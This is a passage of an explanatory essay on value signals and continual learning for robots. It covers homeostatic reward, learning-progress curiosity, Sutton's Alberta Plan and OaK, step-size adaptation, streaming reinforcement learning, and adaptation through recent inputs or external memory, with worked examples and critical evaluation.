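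Homeostatic reward would help the forager when the seasons change. If green turns from food into poison, eating it moves the body away from its set points, and the reward becomes negative without anyone rewriting a table. Hunger also partly replaces the punishment for ignoring good food. A forager that wrongly avoids green runs low on energy, so its drive rises and it receives a small negative reward at every step. But this signal is very crude, because it punishes whatever the agent is doing and doesn't single out the mistake of avoiding green.

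Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A simple version of the argument uses the discount factor γ, a number just below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. If D₀ is the present drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each later step, the rewards add up to

D₀ - (1 - γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + ...)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping its future drives small. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that immediately removes a drive of 1,600 receives a reward of 1,600. If it stays hungry for ten steps and then eats, that reward is worth only 1,600 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 558. It also can't gain by starving itself first, because it loses 1,600 points as its hunger grows before it can win them back by eating. If the designer instead gave one point per meal, the agent could increase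 its total by overeating.

The designer still has to choose a formula for drive, which affects the agent's behaviour. If drive is the squared distance from a target level of 100, an agent at level 120 would earn 400 points by wasting 20 units of energy. Rewarding an agent for removing a surplus makes sense for temperature but not for a battery. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that a sated animal would not deliberately make itself hungry again, and suggests counting only the deviations that need reducing.

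A designer who gives an agent several needs must also choose how to combine them into a single drive. Suppose an agent is 40 units short of food and 100 short of water, and drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. A meal of 20 reduces the drive from √(40² + 100²) ≈ 107.7 to √(20² + 100²) ≈ 102.0, so the reward is 5.7. Without the thirst it would be 20. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this inhibiting effect of an irrelevant drive among the properties of homeostatic reward. If the designer instead defines drive as the sum of the squared shortfalls, thirst has no effect on the reward for food.

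Set points are arguably a form of preprogramming, since somebody has to decide that 100 is the right level, which variables to include and how to combine them. *Linking Homeostasis* points out that a set point can itself move under the agent's control, so a robot might aim for a higher charge before a long trip. But the robot then needs a rule for moving the set point, and that rule must also be either programmed or learned.

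Defenders can answer that this is a much easier kind of preprogramming. An engineer can measure how hot a motor may get before it fails, but nobody can list everything that might overheat it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 paper on simulated agents, also argues that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability depends on them. This is convincing for the agent's own survival, but it doesn't extend to the agent's job. Needing a charged battery doesn't make a robot clean floors, and the robot's needs may conflict with what its users want.

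### Vulnerable machines

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines with vulnerable bodies, which would have to look after themselves as organisms do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, which cites them, defines vulnerability as a circular relation in which the agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. The agent therefore finds it harder to take care of itself as its condition worsens.

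Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per minute and its speed in metres per minute is its charge divided by 100. With a full charge of 100 it can travel about 50 metres before it stops, but with a charge of 50 only about 13. A robot that moved at a constant speed would still have half its range at half charge. The robot that slows as its battery drains therefore has to set off for the charger much earlier, and a policy that waits until the battery is nearly empty will leave it stranded.

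A robot's value signal is harder to dismiss as a label when its body is vulnerable. Darwin VII could have gripped bad blocks without any effect on its body, but this robot suffers consequences if it neglects its battery, whether or not anyone wrote a reward for it. Engineers still have good reason to hesitate, because they normally try to make robots less fragile, and a vulnerable agent that learns by trial and error would harm its body with its early mistakes.

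Recent work mostly develops the idea in theory or simulation. *Homeostatic Coupling* studies pairs of agents, and in one condition each agent can sense its partner's internal state as well as its own. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the reward with deep networks to model feeding. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes a list of internal variables for machines in general, including energy, motor strain, heat and the agent's uncertainty. Each variable has a preferred range instead of a single set point, and the agent subtracts a penalty from its task reward when a variable leaves its range. The variables can also affect the choice of actions directly, so a hot robot might explore less.

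*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, suggests as a direction for research that sensors for pain and pleasure could be the basis for artificial emotions. These emotions would guide algorithms that are now purely cognitive.

### Curiosity as learning progress

An agent driven only by needs has no reason to do anything but keep its variables at their set points once they are there, so it learns nothing that might help when its surroundings change. The psychologist Robert White argued that the need for food, sex and safety could not explain how much animals, especially humans, explore. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) build on his argument in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* and add a practical reason for giving robots curiosity. A robot that learns throughout its lifetime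 should eventually manage thousands of tasks, and nobody wants to design a reward function by hand for each one.

The simplest form of artificial curiosity rewards a robot for experiences it predicts badly. This works in tidy laboratory problems, but in the real world the robot can get stuck on things that stay unpredictable however long it studies them, such as television static. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs into a wall again and again because it can't predict exactly how it will bounce off.

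They therefore reward the robot for learning progress, which is the rate at which its predictions improve. Suppose its average prediction errors in three activities change as follows:

| Activity | Earlier error | Present error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Watching static | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A robot that seeks out prediction errors will watch static on a screen, because static stays unpredictable. If it seeks to improve its predictions instead, it will push a ball until those predictions stop improving, and then lose interest.

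The robot must compare like with like, however. If it turned from the static to the wall and simply compared its latest errors, they would fall from 0.80 to 0.01, and it would seem to have made enormous progress. It could then collect rewards by switching between activities without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues prevent this with an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity:

1. After each action, the robot stores what it sensed, what it did and what happened next.
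2. It sorts these memories into regions, which correspond roughly to kinds of activity. At first there is only one region. When a region contains too many memories (about 250), the robot splits it in two, at the sensor or motor value that best separates different outcomes.
3. Each region has its own predictor, and the robot records how wrong each prediction was.
4. The learning progress of a region is the fall in its average error. The robot averages roughly the last 25 errors and compares the result with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
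5. To choose an action, the robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to and picks the one with the most progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random instead.

The robot forms the regions itself, without being told what kinds of activity exist. Because each region has its own predictor, learning in one can't overwrite what the robot knows about another. Oudeyer and colleagues chose separate predictors over a single large one partly to avoid this kind of forgetting. The drawback is that the robot has to keep all its memories. The researchers estimate that after 34 days it would have about 3 million, taking up 230 megabytes, which is modest even for the computers of 2007.

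They first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy. Of the low, middle and high ranges of sound, one made the toy move at random, one made it stop, and one made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was impossible when the toy moved at random and easy when it jumped, because the distance was then always zero. When the toy stopped, the distance depended on how the robot had set its wheels, so the robot could learn to predict it with some effort.

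After about 250 random steps, the robot mostly made the sound that caused the toy to jump. It later switched to the sound that made the toy stop, and it rarely made the sound that led to random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that always acted at random. It was slower at first because it spent its early time on the jumping toy, which was easy to predict.

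The definition of progress has a drawback in a changing world. The reward is negative when errors increase, so if a familiar object starts to behave differently, the robot's first few surprises make that object less attractive. The robot then has to rely on random actions until its predictions begin to improve. This curiosity would at first steer the forager away from green just when it most needed to find out what had happened.

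Novelty can work better in this respect. The novelty-seeking Lego robot in Merrick's comparison uses a measure of novelty that falls each time the robot meets a stimulus and slowly recovers between encounters. If contact with an avoided item counted as a stimulus, the item would become attractive again after a while, and the forager would escape the hot stove effect by occasionally testing green.

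### The Playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then ran their algorithm on a physical robot, Sony's AIBO, which resembles a small dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, hit or just look at. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. It chose five numbers to set the direction, strength and depth of these movements. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

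The robot did not know that its bites could succeed only where there was something to bite, or that it could detect a swinging toy only while facing it. Random movements almost never produced a successful bite or hit. Each run lasted most of a day, and in the one that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot went through several stages:

- It made all kinds of movement at random.
- It stopped biting and hitting, and only looked around.
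- It bit in all directions, without aiming at anything.
- It hit in all directions.
- It moved its gaze around one of the toys, so that the toy appeared and disappeared.
- It looked at the toy it could bite and bit it successfully.
- It looked at the toy it could hit and hit it successfully.

Looking involves two numbers, biting three and hitting four, so the robot began with the simplest activity and moved on to harder ones. To find out how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to predict their effects, and ran the algorithm 200 times with the model in place of the mat. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and one of repeated successful hitting in 78% of them. The complete sequence, in which looking came first and unaimed movements came before aimed ones, appeared in 34% of the runs.

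This is good evidence that a general value signal can organise learning without a goal for each skill. But besides curiosity, the designers gave the robot a biting movement and a sensor that detected bites, and they marked the toys with patterns that its camera could easily recognise. The robot therefore only had to learn when biting works, which is easier than discovering the movement itself.

The robot's environment was also unusually simple. After every action, the robot waited until the toys had come to rest, so nothing it did affected what it could do next. The algorithm therefore looked only one step ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this setting because it kept the results interpretable and the experiments short. A robot in a kitchen would have to plan for progress that comes only after a series of unrewarding steps.

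The same principle can apply to goals as well as predictions. An agent could set itself the goal of putting a ball in a box and measure how often it succeeds. It would keep practising if its success rate rose from 20% to 50%, and choose another goal if the rate stayed at 0% or 100%. This fits Merrick's description of a value system that detects an important event and triggers the formation of a goal, which a separate system then pursues through reflexes, learning or planning. Lewandowski and colleagues' interactivity is a recent measure related to learning progress.

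### Curiosity and usefulness

Learning progress does not measure whether the knowledge is worth having. A household robot might spend its first week learning how curtains move in the wind, or break glasses by pushing them off a table to learn to predict what happens.

Oudeyer and colleagues reply that playful learning gives an agent skills it may need for tasks nobody can yet foresee. This argument is reasonable, and people make the same one for letting children play. The Playground experiment can't confirm it, though, because the robot had no later task in which biting and hitting would have been useful.

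Designers can make curiosity give way to needs. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest adding learning progress to other rewards with a weight that sets its importance. This combines well with homeostatic reward. With squared distance, a meal of 20 is worth

40 × shortage - 400

where the shortage is the distance below the set point. Suppose the agent can either eat or play, and that the weight makes the progress from playing worth 300. The two options are equal at a shortage of 17.5, so the agent plays while its energy is above 82.5 and eats when it is below. Nobody has to program a switch between the two activities. If the designer doubles the weight, the agent goes on playing until its energy falls to 75.

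The weight therefore sets how much risk the agent takes to learn, and the agent doesn't learn this weight from experience. It would need to be lower for a vulnerable robot than for a sturdy one, and lower for a robot far from its charger than for one kept beside it. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* (Krichmar and Hwu, 2022) lists many more such conflicts, including exploration against exploitation, foraging against defending a territory, and company against solitude. In animals, neuromodulators and hormones regulate many of these. A designer who copied that regulation would have to set the balance for each conflict or find it by search.

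Needs also may not restrain curiosity in time. A robot that has never fallen down the stairs has no bodily signal to warn it about them, and curiosity may draw it to the edge of a staircase because it can make a lot of learning progress there. AIBO could bite and hit anything on its play mat without coming to harm. In a house with stairs, someone would have to put up a gate or build in an aversion to edges.

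## Learning everything from experience at run time

Oudeyer and colleagues' toy robot learned when biting works, but its designers had built in the ability to bite. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, would build in less. He thinks an agent should start with no knowledge of any particular world and that every part of it should keep learning for as long as it runs.

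*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) turns this position into a research programme. Its agent must learn everything from the observations and reward it receives and the actions it sends out, without prepared training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of its surroundings. The plan also requires "temporal uniformity", meaning that the same algorithms, including any for learning, run at every moment, with no separate training phase.

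Learning everything at run time is partly a rule the researchers impose on themselves. They accept that human knowledge can improve an agent's performance, but they give methods that rely on it low priority because, they say, such methods typically don't benefit much from more computing power. The big world hypothesis is another reason to keep learning. A third is that an agent needs some knowledge that other people can't have. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton points out that people can tell him the capital of France is Paris, but nobody tells him which muscles to move to pronounce it. Khurram Javed adds that if he copied Sutton's movements exactly, he would make a different sound. Javed also mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

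### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards can be rare. If a forager finds food after 50 moves, it gets a single signal about the whole series and cannot tell which moves helped. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, gives it a signal to learn from at every move.

The agent keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward it can expect from each situation onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. After each move, it compares its old estimate with what it now knows:

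TD error = reward + γ × V(new situation) - V(old situation)

It then corrects the old estimate:

new V(old situation) = V(old situation) + step size × TD error

The step size is also called the learning rate. The correction works like the delta rule, except that the agent uses the reward plus its own next estimate in place of the true value, which it doesn't need to know.

Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, followed by food worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and the step size 0.5, and let all estimates start at 0. On the first walk nothing changes until the forager steps from C to the food. The TD error is then 1 + 0 - 0 = 1, so V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the move from B to C brings no reward, but the TD error is

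0 + 0.9 × 0.5 - 0 = 0.45

and V(B) rises to 0.225. On the third walk V(A) starts to rise too. With enough repetitions, the estimates settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. From then on, the forager gets useful signals far from the food. If it turns back from B to A, for instance, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171, although no reward has arrived or gone missing.

Eligibility traces speed this up. Each visited cell has a trace, which shrinks at every step by the factor λγ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With λ = 0.8, the traces for C, B and A are 1, 0.72 and about 0.52 when the forager first reaches the food. A single reward then raises the three estimates to 0.5, 0.36 and 0.26.

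A real robot meets too many situations to store a separate value for each, so a neural network has to calculate V, and the agent uses the TD error to adjust the network's weights. In an actor-critic agent, a second network chooses the actions. A positive TD error makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### A step size for every weight

An engineer who trains a network and then stops can choose a step size by trial and error and reduce it towards the end of training. An agent that never stops learning has no end of training, and no engineer to choose a new step size when the world changes. A single step size would also suit some weights badly, because the forager has to revise its estimate of green items quickly when the season changes, while walls are always bad. In the earlier example with a value that flipped every 100 steps, the best step size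 was about 0.5. If an estimate that never needs to change used 0.5 instead of 0.01, noise would add about 66 times as much squared error to it.

Sutton's IDBD algorithm (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta) of 1992 gives every weight its own step size and adjusts it from experience. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out the steps for a learner that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Besides its step size α, each weight has a value h, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. When an example arrives, the learner works out its prediction error and then does three things for each weight:

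1. It adds θ × error × input × h to the natural logarithm of α, where θ is a small constant.
2. It changes the weight by α × error × input, using the new α.
3. It updates the record: new h = h × (1 - α × input²) + α × error × input. (If the bracket is negative, the learner treats it as zero.)

If the weight has been rising and the latest error would raise it again, the step size was probably too small, so IDBD increases it. If the latest error would lower the weight, the earlier changes went too far or followed noise, so IDBD reduces the step size. For example, let α = 0.1, θ = 0.1, h = 0.2 and the input be 1. An error of +1 adds 0.02 to the logarithm of α, which raises α to about 0.102. An error of -1 lowers it to about 0.098. If the error were +1 50 times in a row and h stayed the same, α would rise to about 0.27.

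An input that predicts nothing gets a small step size in this way, because the next examples tend to reverse whatever change it caused. The learner therefore finds out which inputs deserve attention, which helps with the problem of relevance in the previous arguments about what designers can foresee. Sutton also thinks separate step sizes are half of the cure for catastrophic forgetting. If most weights in a network have tiny step sizes, a new example will barely disturb what they store. (The other half is to keep adding new units, as in continual backpropagation.)

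The formula adapts slowly when something that was true for years stops being true. A weight's record h consists of its own recent changes, so a weight with a tiny step size also has a tiny record. After one error of 1, h is 0.1 for a weight with a step size of 0.1 and 0.001 for one with a step size of 0.001. The small step size that preserved the old knowledge therefore grows very slowly at first. The original algorithm also applies only to weighted sums, and a robot needs a deep network.

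### From the Alberta Plan to OaK

The Alberta Plan has twelve steps. The first six develop learning methods that can run indefinitely, beginning with the step sizes of a single weighted sum. Later steps add a learned model of the world and planning, which Sutton and colleagues define as using the model to imagine the results of actions and then improving the agent's behaviour and value estimates accordingly. Steps ten and eleven add more abstract knowledge, and step eleven is an architecture named Oak. Step twelve is an agent that helps another agent, such as a person, make better decisions.

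Sutton presented a fuller version in 2025 as OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a behaviour together with a condition for ending it, such as "walk until you reach the door". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five stages through which the agent continually creates abstractions. Take a robot that keeps running into closed doors:

1. It constructs a feature from its sensor readings, which happens to be active when a door is open. Nobody has told it about doors.
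2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature active.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, in this case by opening the door.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with this model.

The model saves a lot of work in planning. Suppose opening the door takes 20 steps and costs 2 points of effort in total, and that being on the other side is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the plan is worth about

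-2 + 0.99²⁰ × 10 ≈ 6.2

A detour of 80 steps that loses only 1 point is worth about 3.5. The robot can compare the detour with the alternative by making one prediction for each. If it could predict only single steps, it would need 100 predictions, and small errors in each might add up.

Each subproblem keeps the main reward and adds a bonus for ending with the feature active. The robot still counts rewards and penalties along the way, so it has a reason not to open the door by ramming it. The agent also keeps checking whether its features, options and models are useful. If a model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subproblem, and tries another feature. As with curiosity, nobody has to write a goal for each skill. But in OaK, a skill's value depends on how much it helps the agent plan for reward, so the robot has less reason to spend time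 studying things that don't help it do that.

### What exists so far

The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* reports Sutton's own view that OaK is still out of reach because it depends on deep networks that can learn reliably without forgetting. In the 2026 interview he still speaks of implementing the architecture as something his new company will have done "if everything goes right". Its parts are at very different stages:

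| Part | State |
|---|---|
| TD learning and actor-critic methods | in use for decades |
| A separate step size for each weight | IDBD works for weighted sums; versions for deep networks are new |
| Deep networks that learn from each experience once | work in many simulations and a few physical tasks |
| Learning what to perceive and which features to construct | open research problem |
| Subproblems, options and their models | studied separately |
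| An agent that does all of this at once | proposal |

The third row covers streaming reinforcement learning, in which an agent updates its network after every step and then discards the experience. Most deep reinforcement learning instead stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on large random samples of it, which averages out the noise in single experiences. Without a replay buffer, deep networks often failed to learn at all, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Experience Replay, Target Networks, or Batch Updates* calls the stream barrier.

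Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, with Sutton among the co-authors, trace much of the trouble to step sizes that control how far the weights move but not how far the prediction moves. The effect on the prediction also depends on its gradient, meaning how sensitive it is to each weight. If the squares of those sensitivities add up to 0.5, a step size of 0.1 corrects 5% of the error. If they add up to 50, the same step size corrects 500% of it, and the prediction ends up four times as wrong as before, in the opposite direction. Their method first decides what fraction of the error to correct and then works out the step size:

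step size = intended fraction / sum of squared sensitivities

In simulated control tasks and video games, the resulting agents often did about as well as agents with replay buffers. The method also needed less manual preparation. In a task where a simulated four-legged "ant" has to run, an earlier streaming method scored 4,898 with a procedure for rescaling the rewards and 558 without it. The new method scored 5,513 with rescaling and 5,423 without it. One update of SAC, a standard method with a replay buffer, took more than 100 times as much computation as one update of the new method.

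That saving may matter less for a robot than for a data centre. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud et al., 2026) calls streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient", because they use each experience for one update and then discard it. For a physical robot, every experience takes time and adds wear to its joints. Nilaksh and colleagues reduce the inefficiency by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations, so that it learns from an experience even when no reward is involved. OaK's planning might also help, since an agent with a good model can learn from simulated experience without storing the original data.

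### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, the lab is based in Toronto and wants to develop algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data". Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

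The founders themselves describe these as aims. Javed calls the 20-watt agent impossible with current technology, because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab would need to manage with 2,000 watts today. This assumes that the old rate of improvement continues and that working algorithms exist to run on the hardware.

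The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post. The post compares ordinary gradient descent, which attributes each error to all the parameters and so fits noise, with IDBD and a new version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern despite the noise. This is a sensible first result for a group that wants to give every weight its own step size, but the lab was testing its own method, and the result is little evidence of whether a complete agent would work.

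### Learning to walk from nothing

Walking is a good test of whether a robot that starts with no knowledge can learn something useful before it breaks or its owner loses interest, because the robot can fall while learning. Two groups tried this on physical robots in 2022. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues started a four-legged robot on its back. Without any practice in a simulator, it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, and to cope with being pushed within another ten minutes. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine got a similar robot to walk in about 20 minutes.

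Most people would have guessed much longer than an hour, so boredom is a weaker objection than it seems, at least for walking. But both robots stored their experience and trained on it repeatedly, which Oak Lab wants to avoid. Researchers also watched over them, and the robots were small enough to survive their falls. The *DayDreamer* robot also learned a model of its world and used experience simulated by that model to improve its behaviour. By the Alberta Plan's definition, that is planning with a learned model, although Sutton says in the interview that the field has no examples of it. Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered itself, is easier to defend.

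Streaming methods have since reached physical robots too, but on easier tasks. In a 2024 study by Vasan and colleagues, an arm learned to reach for targets and a Roomba learned to navigate, both from scratch. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), who cite that study in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, consider walking and handling objects harder and less efficient to learn this way. They therefore trained their simulated robots by conventional methods first and used streaming only for later learning.

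Their main robot was a four-legged walker that had to reach a goal. After 500,000 steps in familiar conditions, they disabled one of its legs, moved the goals or made the floor slippery, and let it learn for another 1.5 million steps. The table gives the best streaming variant for each change and the better of two versions of PPO, which updates from batches of recent experience.

| Change | Success before adapting | Streaming, peak | Streaming, average | PPO, peak |
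|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg disabled | 6% | 97% | 75% | 49% |
| Goals moved | 0% | 85% | 44% | 9% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% | 4% |

The peaks somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform, because each is the highest of about 150 tests during a run. The paper also gives the slippery floor a friction coefficient of -1.8, which is physically impossible. Even so, the averages show that a robot can recover from an injury by learning from each experience once.

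Other tasks went less well. A simulated arm that had to push a cube to a new place peaked at 78%, then declined to about 20% as it kept learning. A humanoid with impaired joints improved only from 8% to 25% at carrying a box. The decline is more worrying than the low peak, because an agent that never stops learning has no natural point at which to save its best version. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test whether the robots could still manage the original conditions after adapting.

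Learning this way would take long enough to frustrate an owner. At 20 steps a second, 1.5 million steps take almost 21 hours of continuous movement, with many failures. Sharifnassab and colleagues trained some of their simulated agents from scratch for 5 million steps, which would take nearly three days at that rate.

### Copying the first robot

In the interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Because robots are digital, he expects people to copy one that has already learned and let the copy continue from there, so each household won't have to train its own from scratch. Javed accepts any amount of training before release but objects to the learning stopping afterward.

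Copying answers much of the objection well, because if a thousand robots are copies of one, only the original has to go through the falls and the boredom. A copy would also inherit the original's step sizes, and with them some indication of which knowledge has stayed reliable. But somebody still has to raise the original. Javed doubts that developers could take an existing model and update it with the new algorithms, because that model has never learned how fast each of its weights should change. He would train a new one from scratch.

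Copying also makes the position less radical than it first appears, because the buyer of a copied robot gets a heavily preprogrammed machine, even though its knowledge came from another robot's experience and not from an engineer. The copy inherits the original's errors and gaps. If the original only operated in a bungalow, the copy starts with no knowledge of stairs and can learn about them only after encountering some.

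### The reward that stays fixed

In the Alberta Plan, the agent can revise its features, options, models and step sizes, but not its goal of maximising the total of a single number, the reward. Designers also fix the body and the learning algorithms, but only the reward specifies in advance what is good. An error in the reward would affect everything else the agent learns, because the agent keeps the features and options that help it collect more reward.

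A robot that never stops learning also needs a reward for its whole life. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator can compute the reward from information the robot will never have, because they no longer need the reward once training ends. Vitchutripop and colleagues' walker received rewards for getting closer to the goal and penalties for unwanted contacts and high speeds, all measured by the simulator. Outside the simulator, the robot's own sensors would have to supply these measurements, and if a sensor drifted, the robot would keep learning from incorrect ones.

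## Training broadly before deployment, then adapting

Companies such as Physical Intelligence and Skild AI train their robots mostly before deployment, so that the robots depend less on a reward signal afterwards. They train one large network on so many objects, rooms or robot bodies that most of what it encounters in use resembles something in its training data.

The best argument for broad training is that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A robot that has practised with 100 kinds of mug and 100 kinds of shelf may cope with most of the 10,000 possible pairs, even if it has seen only a few of them. The designer only has to make the training varied enough, without foreseeing which pair will cause trouble. Varied training can also teach a network to adapt. If every simulated robot has different legs, no single gait suits them all, so the network does best if it infers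 from recent movements which body it is controlling.

If this view is right, little has to change after deployment. A robot could store what it does learn in its network's weights, in an external memory such as a file of notes, or, with the weights frozen, in the network's recent inputs.

### Vision-language-action models

Many networks that control robot arms are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language, and produces movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web and so already connects the word "cup" with the look of a cup. They then train it on demonstrations, in which people typically steer a robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict what the person did next.

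*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent VLA from Physical Intelligence. It combines a vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters with a separate 860-million-parameter part that generates movements. The company trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and several kinds of robot. When someone asks for an espresso, the model first writes the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup". It then generates a short series of joint and gripper commands, at 50 per second.

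A network that only imitates people is at best as good as their demonstrations. Its errors also accumulate, because each small mistake takes the robot further from the situations the demonstrations covered, making its next action less reliable. If developers freeze the weights at this point, the robot will keep making the same mistakes unless it can adapt in some other way.

### Adaptation through recent inputs

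Work on legged robots shows that a frozen network can adapt to new conditions by using its recent inputs. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, which combines a base policy with an adaptation module. In simulation, the base policy receives the state of the body and a short summary of conditions such as friction and payload. A real robot has no such summary, so the adaptation module learns to estimate it from the robot's latest commands and movements. For example, if a leg moves less than it normally does for a given command, the robot may be carrying a load. Kumar and colleagues trained both parts entirely in simulation, then put them on a four-legged robot, the A1, without further training. The robot walked on sand, pebbles, long grass, stairs and slippery ground.

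Controllers of this kind use only the last few hundred milliseconds of data, which is enough for one body on changing ground but too little to tell many different bodies apart. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended the idea at Skild AI in *LocoFormer*, after Pathak had worked on RMA. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and randomised their masses, joint limits and motor settings. They then trained one network to control all of them without giving it any information about which body it was controlling.

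They also changed the training objective to the total reward over several consecutive attempts by each simulated robot, and the network kept its memory between attempts. A fall in the first attempt therefore did little harm if it helped the network do better in later ones.

The memory consists of segments of 128 time steps. Each layer of the network can draw on information from one segment further back, so a network with six layers can reach

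(6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps

into the past, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second.

Liu and colleagues tested the network in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in its training set. The score is the average distance travelled towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Information about the body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A separate expert for each robot | trained on that robot | 0.99 |
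| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | recent inputs | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer, immediately | recent inputs | 0.96 |
| Similar network with a memory of 64 steps | exact description of its limbs and joints | 0.78 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU) | recent inputs | 0.37 |

The network with the longer memory learned how its legs behaved and did better than a similar network given the designers' exact measurements of the body. This supports the argument against specifying everything in advance. The older type of network did badly despite the same varied training, so broad training isn't enough without a suitable memory.

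In tests on physical robots, Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. It tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. A robot with locked wheels began to step instead of roll, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels. After they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot at first, then moved forward by swinging its thighs much further. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's text and "tens of seconds" according to a caption. Another robot, walking on two legs without ankle motors, fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These demonstrations show that such recoveries are possible, but without success rates we can't tell how often they fail.

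LocoFormer can learn very little about what is good or bad. In training, its reward depended mainly on following commands, staying upright and using little force. On a real robot it receives no reward and nobody labels its attempts. It detects a fall or an unresponsive leg through its sensors and responds in ways that earned reward in simulation. It could not learn, for example, that a particular rug is forbidden or that green mushrooms are poisonous.

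The short memory is less of a problem for injuries, because a locked knee provides new evidence at every step, so the robot doesn't need to remember when it locked. But a poisonous mushroom provides evidence only when the robot eats it, and the robot would forget the experience 18 seconds later.

### Adaptation through an external memory

A robot can keep such experiences for longer by writing them down. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning from Physical Experience*, using GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to control a two-armed robot. The model, whose weights stayed frozen, received camera images and the robot's position and replied with one command at a time, such as moving a gripper.

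The model had three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as picking up a key or moving bread with tongs. It succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without any record of its earlier actions, and in 19 with a history of its actions and their results. The full system, LEXP, succeeded in 23.

LEXP adds a planner and an experience module to the history. The planner divides the task into subtasks and tracks which are complete. The experience module then compares what the robot tried with what the cameras show, and stores lessons that remain available after the original events have dropped out of the history. Each lesson records what happened, when it applies, what evidence supports it and what remains uncertain. New evidence can replace an old lesson, and if a lesson conflicts with the robot's current observation, the observation takes priority.

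In one series with the tongs, the model took 333 seconds to determine that it should turn them so a camera could see their tips. It stored a lesson about checking the tips. In the next two attempts, it took 88 and 83 seconds to move the camera on its free arm for a better view. This is an example of experience from one attempt speeding up the next, although the task stayed the same.

The jump from 2 to 19 successes is much too large to be chance, but the evidence for the stored lessons is weaker than the evidence for the history. On three tasks, LEXP succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts with stored lessons and 3 of 9 without them. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. These three tasks also account for all of the net gain of four successes over history alone, so the test covers the tasks on which LEXP looked best.

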